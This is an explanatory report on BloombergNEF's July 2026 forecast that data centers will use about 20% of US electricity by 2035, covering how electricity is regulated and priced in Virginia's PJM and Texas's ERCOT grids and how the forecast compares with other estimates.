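# What BloombergNEF's July 2026 data center forecast means for the power grids of Virginia and Texas

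## How electricity is supplied and paid for in Virginia and Texas

Data centers are large buildings full of computers that store and process data for websites, cloud services and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. They use electricity day and night, both to run the computers and to cool them. In July 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast that data centers will use about 20% of US electricity by 2035, with higher shares in Virginia and Texas. The two states supply and charge for electricity very differently, so the same data center would strain different institutions and affect household bills in different ways in each state.

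### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Energy is the amount used over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), gigawatt-hours (GWh, 1,000 MWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh, 1,000 GWh). *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Virginia legislature's audit commission, JLARC, estimates that a town of 10,000 people needs about 10 MW. A small data center needs 5 to 20 MW, and a larger one needs 100 MW or more.

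A data center with a full capacity of 100 MW rarely draws all of that. If it draws 70% on average, a share that engineers call its utilization, it uses 100 MW × 0.70 × 8,760 hours = 613,200 MWh a year, or about 613 GWh. That is about as much as 51,000 households would use at 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, the amount Virginia's regulator considers typical.

A factory that drew 1,000 MW for 613 hours and then shut for the rest of the year would use the same energy but need ten times as much generating and line capacity. Forecasts of data centers' share of electricity count energy, but shortages happen when there is too little power in the few hours of the year when demand is highest.

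### Virginia: a regional grid and a local monopoly

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it in bulk, and a distribution network of substations and street-level lines delivers it to houses at lower voltage. Dominion Energy, Virginia's main utility, generates, transmits and distributes electricity within a much larger regional system that PJM Interconnection coordinates.

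PJM covers all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, with more than 67 million people, according to PJM's *Who We Are*. It directs the operation of power lines and generators, all of which other companies own, and runs the wholesale market where power plants sell their output. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates PJM.

PJM has little control over supply. It plans transmission centrally and requires utilities to secure enough generating capacity for the next three years of expected demand, plus a reserve margin above the expected peak. But it cannot order anyone to build a power plant, as JLARC points out, and it cannot stop an owner from closing one, though it can pay to keep a plant open for a while. It has to rely mostly on prices to influence supply. Plants in PJM earn money from the energy they sell and from capacity auctions, which pay them to promise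 to be available in a future year.

Dominion serves more than 2.7 million customers, and no other utility may compete for them, according to *The Path to Affordable Power*, which Gonzalez and Wilson (2026) wrote for the advocacy group Clean Virginia. Households cannot choose another supplier, but some data centers can, because a state program lets very large customers buy their generation from third parties. Elsewhere in Virginia, the distributor is Appalachian Power or one of 13 customer-owned cooperatives. Although the cooperatives are relatively small, JLARC expected about 60% of the growth in data centers to fall in their territories, and most of them plan to buy the energy for it on PJM's market.

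The State Corporation Commission (SCC) sets what Dominion may charge, using a long-established method described in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026). A regulator calculates the rate base, which is the value of the plants, lines and other equipment that the utility has in service, less depreciation. It multiplies the rate base by an allowed rate of return, then adds operating expenses such as fuel, maintenance and taxes. The total is the revenue that the utility may collect, and the regulator divides it among the customers. At an allowed return of 7%, for example, $1 billion of new lines would add $70 million to that revenue in the first year, before depreciation and running costs. A utility regulated this way earns more by building more, and the SCC must judge whether the construction is necessary.

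The Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC) reviews Dominion's base rates every two years, and its *Final Order* (2025) set them for 2026 and 2027. Other charges change between reviews, including riders that recover the cost of particular projects and a fuel charge that follows the price of fuel. In July 2025, an increase in the fuel charge added about $8.95 to a typical monthly bill, according to figures in the SCC's *Status Report* (2025).

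Dominion may soon have a new owner, NextEra Energy, which owns Florida Power & Light. The two companies signed a merger agreement in May 2026. All Virginia News' *SCC staff* (2026) reported in October that SCC staff had advised against approving the deal as filed, but said they would not oppose it if the companies accepted further conditions. By 30 November the companies had agreed to 50 of the 57 conditions but were resisting a majority-independent board, according to DiGangi's *Dominion and NextEra make final pitch on merger to Virginia regulators* (2026). The SCC had not yet ruled on the merger at that date.

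### Texas: one state, competing sellers

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid that lies wholly within the state and is not synchronized with the rest of the country's, according to FERC's *ERCOT Website*. FERC therefore does not regulate ERCOT's market. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) and the state legislature oversee it instead. ERCOT covers nearly all of Texas, and utilities outside it take part in markets that FERC regulates, according to the Baker Institute's *Connecting Past and Future*.

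A 1999 law opened much of the Texas electricity market to competition. Households in many areas can choose their electricity retailer, and ERCOT manages switching between retailers for about 7 million homes and other premises. Retailers buy power wholesale and sell it at a price set by competition. The company that owns the local wires is still a monopoly, and the PUCT regulates its charges.

Plants in ERCOT earn their money mainly by selling energy. There is no capacity auction, and a plant is paid nothing simply for having electricity available, except through certain reserve services (ERCOT, 2025). ERCOT runs a day-ahead market and a real-time market that adjusts output every five minutes. In both, it accepts the cheapest offers that can meet demand. If the lines are not congested, the last plant needed sets the price for all of them.

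Suppose that wind and solar farms offer 40 GW at $5 per MWh, efficient gas plants offer 30 GW at $35, and old gas plants offer 5 GW at $90. When demand is 65 GW, every seller receives $35. If new data centers add 6 GW of demand, every seller receives $90, including the wind farms, whose costs have not changed. Real bills would change less abruptly because many buyers sign contracts in advance. PJM's energy market sets prices in the same way, but ERCOT relies more on these prices. Its rules raise them further as spare capacity runs down, even before a shortage begins. Plants that stand idle most of the year have to recover their costs during those expensive hours, whereas PJM covers part of such costs through its capacity auctions.

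### Who regulates what

| | Virginia (Dominion) | Texas (inside ERCOT) |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale market rules | FERC | PUCT |
| Sharing of transmission costs among utilities | FERC | PUCT |
| Siting of new transmission lines | SCC | PUCT |
| Household price | SCC | Competing retailers in many areas; PUCT for the wires charges |

In Virginia, FERC regulates the wholesale electricity market and the state regulates retail service. A data center involves both regulators because it is a retail customer large enough to affect the wholesale market. In June 2026 FERC told regional grid operators to fix their rules on data centers (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). Yet in October it rejected most of a PJM plan for cutting off large customers that bring no matching new generation, in part because the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction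 (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Inside ERCOT, a single Texas commission, which answers to the state legislature, can write the rules for both the wholesale market and retail customers.

### What a household pays for

In October 2025, the monthly bill for a Dominion household using 1,000 kWh was $159.57. The main parts of the bill cover generation, transmission and distribution. In 2023, generation and transmission together came to about $90 a month, according to JLARC, and distribution and some smaller charges made up the rest of that year's bill. Texans in competitive areas also pay for all three, but their retailer decides how to price them.

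A new data center can raise or lower the generation part of the bill. Imagine a utility that sells 100 TWh a year at a total cost of $10 billion, or 10 cents per kWh. New data centers then buy another 10 TWh. If the utility can supply them for 6 cents per kWh because it has half-idle plants, the average cost falls to about 9.6 cents. If it must build new plants and the extra energy costs 14 cents per kWh, the average rises to about 10.4 cents. Whether other customers pay that increase depends on cost allocation, the rules that divide costs among customers. If the utility charges the data centers the full 14 cents, other customers still pay 10 cents.

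The record so far favors the optimistic case, up to a point. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that from 2019 to 2024 the states with faster growth in demand generally had smaller price increases, and some had real declines. Utilities were spending mostly to replace old equipment, and more sales spread that cost more thinly. But new plants and lines now cost more, and in 2025 the average US household price rose more than twice as fast as inflation, for several reasons of which data centers were only one. Virginia and Texas, where prices had earlier fallen in real terms, both saw real increases that year. (The review had support from Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds data centers, although it gives the critics of the industry a fair hearing.)

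Careful cost allocation does not fully protect other customers from rising costs. JLARC's consultants found in 2024 that data centers in Virginia were paying the full cost of serving them. JLARC still expected other customers' costs to rise, because existing rates were not suited to a sudden increase in construction for a few very large users. Also, when scarcity raises the wholesale price, the increase applies to every buyer, whatever their customer class.

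Transmission costs are harder to trace to the customers who cause them. A data center helps pay for the lines that everyone shares, but it may also need new ones, and a utility can often describe a new line as an improvement to the whole system and spread the cost over all its customers. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that put such costs at $4.3 billion in 2024 across seven PJM states, including Virginia. They also cite an analysis of Virginia and three other states in which a typical 100 MW data center paid about $3.4 million more in 2025 than the extra cost of serving it. Both findings can be true, because a data center's total bill can exceed the extra cost of serving it even when other customers help pay for its power line. In August 2026 the SCC ordered Dominion to develop a policy that assigns transmission costs directly to data centers (News From The States, *SCC orders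 Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs*, 2026).

Distribution costs are the least affected by data centers. Large data centers mostly bypass the local network and connect to transmission lines through their own substations, and Dominion's contracts require minimum payments that recover the cost of those substations. JLARC found one way that costs could indirectly reach other customers. If the utility raises the voltage of a line to serve a data center, it may have to upgrade every other substation on that line.

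### Why a large, steady load is hard to serve

A data center building usually takes 12 to 18 months to construct. A power plant takes five years or more even under favorable circumstances, and a major transmission line often takes five to seven. So a company that breaks ground on a data center in January 2027 could want its 100 MW by the middle of 2028, while a power plant begun on the same day would not run before 2032. The plant might also never be finished. Only 29% of the generation projects that applied to join PJM's grid succeeded in 2018, before a backlog made matters worse.

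The size and steadiness of data centers' demand make the mismatch worse. Some planned campuses in Virginia will draw well over 1,000 MW, more than the state's largest nuclear reactor produces. Data center companies told JLARC that they have little room to reduce use at peak times, because their customers' computing drives it. Solar power, in theory the quickest remedy, fits such a steady load poorly. Virginia's solar farms produce about a quarter of their rated output over a year, so matching the average 70 MW used by the data center described earlier would take about 280 MW of panels and, at JLARC's assumed 7.5 acres per MW, about 2,100 acres. The building would still need another source at night. One advantage of steady demand is that data centers keep paying for plants and lines during hours when other customers hardly use them.

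When supply cannot keep up with demand, utilities keep old plants running or make new customers wait. In 2022 Dominion stopped connecting new data centers in Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, for three months because the transmission lines could not carry more power. In July 2024 it warned that large new connections anywhere in its transmission zone would take 12 to 36 months longer. Virginia's utilities must serve every customer in their territory, though not immediately. JLARC found it unclear whether they may delay service because of a shortage of generation rather than transmission.

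Building early carries the opposite risk. Power plants and lines last for decades, and if the data centers are never built, or later close, Dominion's remaining customers could have to pay for what it built. In ERCOT, the owner of an unneeded power plant bears that loss, but Texans would still pay for an unneeded power line.

### Why the data centers came

Data-processing companies settled in Northern Virginia in the mid-20th century to be near their federal customers. In the 1990s, an internet exchange point, where networks connect to one another, drew telecommunications and internet companies. Fiber-optic cable, cheap and reliable power, available land and the convenience of being near other data centers attracted further development. By 2024 the region had 13% of the world's reported data center capacity, and Loudoun County had about half of Virginia's data center industry.

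Virginia has also subsidized data centers since 2010 by exempting their computers and other equipment from sales tax. To qualify, they must generally create at least 50 jobs and invest $150 million, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). The exemption saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. By March 2026, its estimated cost had reached $1.9 billion a year and lawmakers were considering whether to reduce or end the exemption, according to WSLS's *Virginia data center tax exemption could cost state $1.9 billion annually* (2026).

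Data center growth in Texas owes less to history than it does in Virginia, and more to available land. Texas fits JLARC's general list of what developers look for, which is led by land, energy, fiber and a friendly business climate. Like Virginia, it also offers a sales tax exemption. Artificial intelligence has helped Texas because training a large model, unlike processing a payment, doesn't require computers near their users, so developers can build wherever there is land and a prospect of power.

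## The BloombergNEF forecast and its regional figures

BloombergNEF expects the United States to have 118 GW of data centers in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. These figures come from *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), the firm's public summary of a report it published for clients on 21 July. Data centers use 5.9% of US electricity now and would use about 12% in 2030 and 20% in 2035 under the forecast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). The same article puts the 2035 share at 34% in PJM and 22% in ERCOT.

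The regional shares are less well documented than the national ones. BloombergNEF's public summary gives no percentage for any state or grid region. Neither does Axios (2026), which quotes the full report, though it says demand is concentrated in ERCOT and PJM. Tom's Hardware credits the two shares, 34% for PJM and 22% for ERCOT, to the news site TechCrunch, and ITdaily's *AI data centers could consume a fifth of all US power* also gives them as shares of electricity. But a Chinese summary of the TechCrunch story, 凤凰网's *彭博预计到2035年，美国数据中心用电量将增至目前4倍* (2026), describes ERCOT's 22% as a share of generating capacity. Electricity is the more likely reading, because the national 20% and PJM's 34% are both shares of electricity.

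### From gigawatts to a share of electricity

The 194 GW is installed capacity, although the headline in Tom's Hardware calls it usage. If every data center ran at full capacity all year, together they would use 194 × 8.76, or about 1,700 TWh. US power plants generated 4,514 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global. If the country uses 5,000 to 6,000 TWh in 2035, the 20% national share that BloombergNEF forecasts for data centers would be 1,000 to 1,200 TWh, which is 59% to 71% of 1,700. BloombergNEF's capacity and share figures are therefore consistent if average utilization is in that range. At full capacity, the data centers' share would be 28% to 34%.

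Another check doesn't require guessing the national total for 2035. Data centers' present 5.9% of 4,514 TWh is about 266 TWh, which leaves about 4,248 TWh for everyone else. (Generation slightly exceeds consumption because power lines lose some energy.) If everyone else's use stayed flat and data centers reached 20% of the total, the total would be 4,248 ÷ 0.80 = 5,310 TWh. Data centers would use 1,062 TWh of it, at a utilization of about 62%.

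That is close to what other BloombergNEF figures imply. The firm expects the capacity of the hyperscalers (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon Web Services) to triple to 57 GW over the next decade, and other operators' capacity to grow nearly fivefold to 138 GW. Those forecasts imply that the country has roughly 48 GW today, and 266 TWh from 48 GW is 63% utilization. Worldwide, data centers had 84 GW of capacity in 2025 and used 500 TWh, according to BloombergNEF data in City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050*. Those figures imply 68% utilization.

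Each ten-percentage-point increase in utilization across 194 GW adds about 170 TWh of electricity use a year, the output of about 19 large reactors running nonstop. BloombergNEF expects training and running AI models to take up more than half of US capacity, and it notes that utilization varies by type of computing. If AI data centers have higher utilization than the rest, the same 194 GW will use more electricity.

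### Two grid regions, not two states

BloombergNEF forecasts that data centers will use 34% of the electricity in PJM, the regional grid that includes Virginia, and 22% in ERCOT, which covers most of Texas, compared with 20% nationally. A modest share like ERCOT's can still mean a lot of construction, because the share also depends on how much electricity everyone else uses. For example, 22% is 132 TWh a year on a grid that uses 600 TWh, and 176 TWh on one that uses 800 TWh.

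As an illustration of what the shares could mean in gigawatts, suppose that in 2035 PJM uses a fifth of the country's electricity, ERCOT uses a tenth, and data centers have the same utilization everywhere. PJM would then have about 66 GW of the 194 GW of data centers, and ERCOT about 21 GW. Data centers would use about 16% of electricity in the rest of the country. If ERCOT instead used 15% of the country's electricity, the 22% share for data centers there would correspond to about 32 GW.

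PJM's 34% is an average over its whole region. Virginia's share is very probably higher, given how many data centers northern Virginia already has, but nobody can work out how much higher from the regional figure. Suppose Virginia uses 15% of PJM's electricity in 2035. The regional average would be 34% if data centers took 60% of Virginia's electricity and about 29% of the rest of PJM's, but also if they took 40% of Virginia's and about 33% of the rest.

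ERCOT's share is a better guide to Texas, because ERCOT covers nearly all of the state. BloombergNEF did give a figure for Texas itself in its previous forecast, in December 2025, when it expected the state's data center capacity to more than double to 14 GW by 2035, with possible strain on the grid from 2028 (Axios, 2025). That figure is for capacity rather than share of electricity. It also predates the July increase, and scaling it up by the national increase would be a guess.

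The December forecast also expected data center capacity in PJM to reach 31 GW by 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. The July summary says the new national forecast for 2030 is 52% higher than December's, so the December figure must have been about 78 GW, with PJM accounting for about 40% of it. Utility Dive describes the 31 GW as an addition over five years rather than a total, which would make PJM's share larger still. In either case, PJM's high share in 2035 continues a concentration that BloombergNEF had already forecast.

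None of these shares describes the hours when a grid is most likely to run short. In a hypothetical region that uses 1,000 TWh a year, 34% of it in data centers that run steadily, the data centers would draw about 39 GW at all hours. All other customers would average 75 GW but might reach 130 GW on the hottest afternoon. Data centers would then account for 39 GW out of 169 GW, or 23%. That is less than their 34% share of the year's energy, but the region would still need 39 GW more supply that afternoon than it would without them.

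The 34% and 22% shares may also overstate demand on the grids. Many developers plan to build gas plants beside their data centers, and neither Tom's Hardware nor ITdaily says whether the shares include electricity from those plants. Any overstatement could be large in Texas, which has more planned on-site gas than any other state.

### How BloombergNEF turns announcements into a forecast

BloombergNEF starts with its pipeline, a list of announced projects, and estimates how many of them developers will finish and when. It uses historic build rates to estimate how many, Mark Daly, a co-author of the report, told Latitude Media. As a simplified example, if developers announce ten campuses of 1 GW each, and seven in ten such projects were finished in the past, the forecast counts 7 GW.

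In July, BloombergNEF separated developers by type for the first time and found that hyperscalers take an average of 5.3 years to develop a data center, while other developers take 8.4 years. Most of the difference arises before construction, in a phase that lasts 3 years for hyperscalers and 5.7 years for the others. Construction takes 2.3 years for hyperscalers and 2.7 years for the others. JLARC's figure of 12 to 18 months, in the previous section, is for a single building. At BloombergNEF's averages, a project started in July 2026 would open in late 2031 if a hyperscaler develops it and in late 2034 if another developer does.

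These timelines are hard to reconcile with the new figure for 2030. BloombergNEF attributes the increase mainly to projects that joined the pipeline after December 2025, and most of the new capacity comes from the slower group. A project that takes the average 8.4 years would need to have started by mid-2022 to open by the end of 2030. Many developers may have been working for years before they announced anything, and BloombergNEF finds that development is getting faster. Even so, the 2030 forecast seems to depend on many developers finishing faster than average.

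BloombergNEF also produced a second scenario, meant as an upper bound, based on expected sales of AI chips instead of announced projects. If nothing else limited construction, the chips would require 325 GW of new data center capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. The 207 GW covers only capacity added over those ten years, so it is not directly comparable with the 194 GW total for 2035. The comparable figure in the main forecast is about 144 GW, which is 63 GW less than in the chip-based scenario.

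BloombergNEF attributes the 63 GW gap to energy constraints. The real gap is wider, because the chip scenario counts only AI servers, while the main forecast covers every kind of data center. The firm says the gap could close if companies bought fewer chips, installed more of them abroad, or replaced old chips sooner so that new ones used existing space and power. It could also close if developers built data centers and power supplies at an unprecedented rate. The scenario is therefore useful mainly for showing that BloombergNEF does not think a chip shortage is limiting US data centers, rather than as evidence that 207 GW will be built.

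### Three forecasts in fifteen months

In April 2025 BloombergNEF expected the United States to have 78 GW of data centers in 2035. In December it raised the figure to 106 GW, after developers had announced more than 140 further projects, according to E&E News' *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought*. Nearly a quarter of the projects it had added over the previous year exceeded 500 MW, more than double the proportion a year earlier, the American Public Power Association reported. BloombergNEF was still using 106 GW at a conference in April 2026, according to Energy Connects' *Supply Crunch Threatens US Need for 106 Gigawatts of New Power* (2026). Its July 2026 forecast was 194 GW.

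The table shows the estimated effect on the national share, assuming 62% utilization and no growth in anyone else's use, as in the calculation above.

| Date of forecast | US data centers in 2035 | Implied share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 78 GW | 9% |
| December 2025 | 106 GW | 12% |
| July 2026 | 194 GW | 20% |

BloombergNEF now expects data centers to use about 12% of US electricity in 2030, a share that its December forecast implied for 2035.

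Part of the jump may be BloombergNEF catching up with less cautious forecasters. In covering the December forecast, E&E News noted that BloombergNEF tended to expect less growth than the federal government and other analysts. Even the 106 GW was low compared with estimates from Goldman Sachs, BCG and McKinsey, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025).

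BloombergNEF attributes the increase in its forecast to the pipeline, which grew by 101 GW after December. The forecast for 2035 rose by 88 GW over the same period, nearly as much. That is surprising because the method allows for some announced projects failing, so each new gigawatt in the pipeline should add less than a gigawatt to the forecast. Shorter development times may explain part of the increase, by bringing older projects forward into the years before 2035. The public summary does not separate these effects, which makes the forecast harder to judge.

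Other forecasters have also raised their numbers, but the full report, as quoted by Axios, still finds "a spread of over 100GW between the lowest and highest forecasts". BloombergNEF's 12% for 2030 is nonetheless within the range of 9% to 17% in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI).

In November, BloombergNEF published *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a study commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies on connection policies. It forecasts that data centers worldwide will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7% of global electricity. This is compatible with the July figures, since the 1,062 TWh estimated above for the United States would be about 45% of that total. The study's headline findings do not update the July figures for US capacity or share.

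### Builders without a record

Of the 100 largest projects announced in the United States, 52, totaling 87 GW, come from companies that have never built a data center. Experienced developers are also attempting much larger projects than before. In early 2015, the 100 largest projects were a median of 2.1 times the size of the largest project their developer had previously delivered, according to BloombergNEF. By late 2025, the median had risen to 8.7 times.

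Subtracting the 87 GW from the 194 GW would be wrong, because the 87 GW is announced capacity and the forecast already assumes that some announced projects will fail. BloombergNEF also cautions that inexperience may cause problems in carrying out the projects without leading to cancellations. However, the historic build rates may not hold for a newcomer's first campus of 1,000 MW or more, because they come from a time when the typical large project was a smaller step up for its developer. Daly acknowledged to Latitude Media that the rates could be "too generous", given how many obstacles developers now face.

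Those obstacles include competition for workers and electrical equipment, long waits for grid connections, and public opposition. Fifteen state legislatures have considered temporary bans on data center development, though nearly half of those proposals had failed by July. New York's governor enacted the first statewide moratorium that month. Tom's Hardware cites projections that close to half of the data centers planned for 2026 will be late or cancelled, and puts the wait for some high-power transformers at up to five years. Still, developers have money and a strong motive to keep building. Latitude Media puts the combined investment of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at as much as $700 billion this year.

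Some of the announced demand may never have been serious. Utility Dive reports that some analysts expect much of the proposed capacity to disappear, in part because of duplicate requests. The best evidence comes from Ohio, inside PJM's territory. After the utility Ohio Power introduced a tariff that made large customers commit money, its pipeline of requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF. Utility requests are not the same as BloombergNEF's announced projects, and some of the developers who left may have gone elsewhere. But the size of the drop suggests that a large volume of proposals is weak evidence of future demand when submitting one costs little.

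### Grid connections and on-site gas

BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a single year, which is slower than its main forecast requires. If that rate doesn't improve, developers will have to build 48 GW of on-site gas plants by 2035 for the forecast to come true. That figure roughly matches the gap between forecast growth and grid connections. Going from about 48 GW of data centers today to 194 GW means adding 146 GW, and ten years of connections at 10 GW a year would cover 100 GW of that, leaving 46 GW.

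Press reports of the full study give a lower record than the 10 GW in BloombergNEF's summary, and none of these accounts explains the difference. Tom's Hardware puts the record at 7.1 GW in a year and reports that, if the grid repeated it every year through 2035, supply would still fall 19 GW short after counting on-site gas. Krawczyk's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won’t fix the problem* gives the same shortfall and rounds the record to 7 GW. This shortfall is what remains after developers have built some on-site gas, so it is not comparable to the 48 GW of on-site gas they would have to build. Whichever record is right, repeating it every year would not be enough to connect all the data centers in the forecast.

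Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas capacity, more than two and a half times the 48 GW needed in the main forecast. BloombergNEF could find a target start date for only 56% of it, or about 69 GW. That would still be enough if developers built most of it. For the higher chip scenario, the firm doubts there is enough credible gas capacity unless data centers get grid connections much faster.

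Very little of this gas capacity exists yet. In March 2026, data centers worldwide had 2 GW of on-site gas plants operating, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Another 114 GW was planned, almost 90% of it in the United States, but only about 7.5 GW was under construction. Latitude Media reported that most of the projects in the July total had not named an equipment supplier. Some that had started up, including the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had reported performance problems, which BloombergNEF took as a sign that others might be slow to reach full output.

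BloombergNEF expects most data centers to connect to the grid eventually, and many developers see on-site gas plants as a way to start operating while they wait. Some of the demand that these plants serve at first would therefore move to PJM and ERCOT once the connections are ready.

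## Current data center use in the two states, and what other forecasters expect

BloombergNEF forecasts that data centers will use 20% of US electricity in 2035, and its figure for their present share, 5.9%, is also an estimate. Utilities report their sales to the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) by broad type of customer, such as residential, commercial or industrial, with no separate category for data centers, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026). Other researchers, using different methods, have estimated the present share at about 2% to 6%. Their forecasts differ even more, partly because the researchers count different things.

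### A count of 403 hyperscale sites

In November 2026 the journal *Nature Sustainability* published a Harvard-led estimate for hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, which mostly serve big cloud companies. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues started with a commercial list of 675 sites, according to their 2026 preprint of the study, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. They matched the addresses to building outlines on a public map and checked aerial images for large, uniform buildings with electrical equipment nearby. They kept the 403 sites whose floor area they could establish. They had power capacity records for 397 of these and estimated capacity for the other six from floor area, climate and grid region.

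They then estimated each site's annual electricity use by multiplying its capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year and by an assumed utilization, 58% in their central case. The sites average 39.9 MW, including cooling, for a total of about 16.1 GW. At 58% utilization, the sites would use about 82 TWh a year, equal to 1.8% of US electricity use from May 2024 to April 2025.

The 58% is the least certain part of the calculation. Operators size their electrical equipment for the worst cooling conditions and leave room for more computers, so a site's average draw is well below its capacity, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. With 48% the total falls to 68 TWh, and with 70% it rises to 99 TWh. A second calculation, based on how much cooling data centers need in different climates, gave about 59%. This only partly confirms the 58%, because both calculations make a similar assumption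 about the load on ordinary servers.

### Why 1.8% and 5.9% can both be right

The Harvard-led study's share is lower than BloombergNEF's mainly because the study covers fewer data centers. It includes 403 sites, while BloombergNEF's dataset has about 6,700 worldwide, according to Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*. Utilization can't explain the gap, because even if all 403 sites ran at full capacity all year, they would use 141 TWh, or about 3% of the country's electricity.

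Guidi and colleagues compare their total of 82 TWh with figures from the International Energy Agency, which put all US data centers at about 200 TWh in 2024, including roughly 120 TWh at hyperscale sites. On those figures, their total leaves out about 38 TWh at hyperscale sites that they could not verify and about 80 TWh at other data centers. These omissions account for most of the gap between their total and BloombergNEF's 5.9%, which is about 266 TWh. Growth since 2024 probably accounts for much of the remaining 66 TWh. Edwards (2026), in *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, quotes Guidi as saying that use "could already be substantially larger now in 2026."

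Other counts of the whole industry are close to these. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, puts US data centers at 256 TWh, or 6% of the country's electricity, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. *Powering Intelligence*, an EPRI brief by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, estimates 177 to 192 TWh for 2024, or 4% to 5%. EPRI's estimate is slightly below the International Energy Agency's, even though it includes small sites and cryptocurrency mines. Estimates of current use therefore still disagree, but by much less than the gap between 1.8% and 5.9% suggests.

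### Virginia and Texas today

Virginia has 142 of the 403 sites, more than any other state. Guidi and colleagues estimate that the Virginia sites used 21.0 TWh, about a quarter of the sample's national total. A Grist article republished by Fortune compares the study's state totals with all the electricity sold in each state in 2024. The sites' use equalled 18.6% of sales in Oregon, 15.5% in Virginia and 13.1% in Iowa. The original article, *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026), reports a share of 10% or more in at least four states.

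Virginia's share is almost certainly higher than 15.5%, because the study leaves out smaller data centers and the hyperscale sites it could not verify. EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) reports that the state's commercial electricity sales rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, and that data centers drove most of the growth. That increase exceeds the 21.0 TWh that the study attributes to all of its Virginia sites, although the sales period ends several months after the study's.

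Dominion Energy estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. This figure covers only that company's customers and leaves out the cooperatives. For Virginia as a whole, EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) puts the present share at more than 25%.

Texas is harder to estimate. The study found only 22 hyperscale sites there, using 4.6 TWh, about 1% of the roughly 475 TWh the state uses in a year. But Guidi and colleagues leave out cryptocurrency mines, which use a great deal of power and are numerous in Texas. With mining included, the state's data center demand is comparable to Virginia's, according to Energy Central's *Powering Intelligence*, an article on EPRI's state results. In a chart in Scott (2026), *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, a set of EPRI slides, Texas's share is somewhat above the national share and well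 below Virginia's. The 1% is best read as the share of one group of sites, most of them built before the current boom in Texas.

### How the size of a state changes the share

Data centers can use similar amounts of electricity in Texas and Virginia but account for very different shares of each state's total, because Texas uses far more electricity for everything else. The study's figures imply that Virginia's utilities sold about 135 TWh in 2024. If data centers used 34 TWh in each state, they would account for 25% of Virginia's electricity but only 7% of Texas's 475 TWh.

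If data center use doubled to 68 TWh in each state and nobody else's use changed, Virginia's total would rise to 169 TWh and the data center share to 40%. Texas's total would rise to 509 TWh and the share to 13%. If other customers in Texas also used 30% more, because of new factories or a growing population, the share would be less than 11%, even though data centers would still use 68 TWh.

Total electricity demand is growing quickly in Texas. EIA expects it to rise by about 10% a year in ERCOT between 2025 and 2027, compared with 3.2% in PJM, according to Construction Owners' *data centers may spike texas power prices*. Data centers cause part of that growth, so they raise both total demand and their share of it.

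### What other forecasters expect

Like BloombergNEF, EPRI starts from lists of projects and assumes that developers will finish only some of them. Its Low scenario includes most of the data centers under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning, and data centers use 9% of US electricity in 2030. The Medium scenario includes all projects under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of early ones, which raises the share to 13%. The High scenario includes all projects under construction or in advanced planning and 30% of early ones, which raises the share to 17%.

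Blanford and colleagues put data centers' share of Virginia's electricity use in 2030 at 39% to 57% across these scenarios. (EPRI's February FAQs give a slightly higher range, 41% to 59%.) In the Medium scenario, data centers use more than 20% of the electricity in eight states, not including Texas.

S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts the grid power supplied to US data centers at 64.4 GW in 2025 and forecasts 183.2 GW for 2030. Its figures cover hyperscale, leased and cryptocurrency sites, including their cooling and lighting. Virginia was on pace for 16.6 GW in 2026, up 27.7% in a year, and Texas for 13.5 GW, up 35.9%.

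In *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026), the economic research firm Rhodium Group modeled a high case in which data centers' annual growth rate is 30% higher through 2030, and 25% higher through 2035, than it had assumed in September 2025. In this case, data centers use the equivalent of 14% of US generation in 2030 and 18% in 2035, compared with 10% and 12% in the firm's baseline. The high case tests how the grid would respond to more demand, and the firm doesn't present it as the most likely outcome.

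| Source | Area | Year | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidi and colleagues | US | May 2024 to April 2025 | Energy used by 403 hyperscale sites | 82 TWh (1.8%) |
| Guidi and colleagues | Virginia | May 2024 to April 2025 | Energy used by 142 hyperscale sites | 21.0 TWh (15.5% of 2024 sales) |
| Guidi and colleagues | Texas | May 2024 to April 2025 | Energy used by 22 hyperscale sites | 4.6 TWh (about 1%) |
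| EPRI | US | 2030 | Energy used by all data centers and crypto mines | 380 to 790 TWh (9% to 17%) |
| EPRI | US | 2030 | Capacity of the computers alone | 56 to 132 GW |
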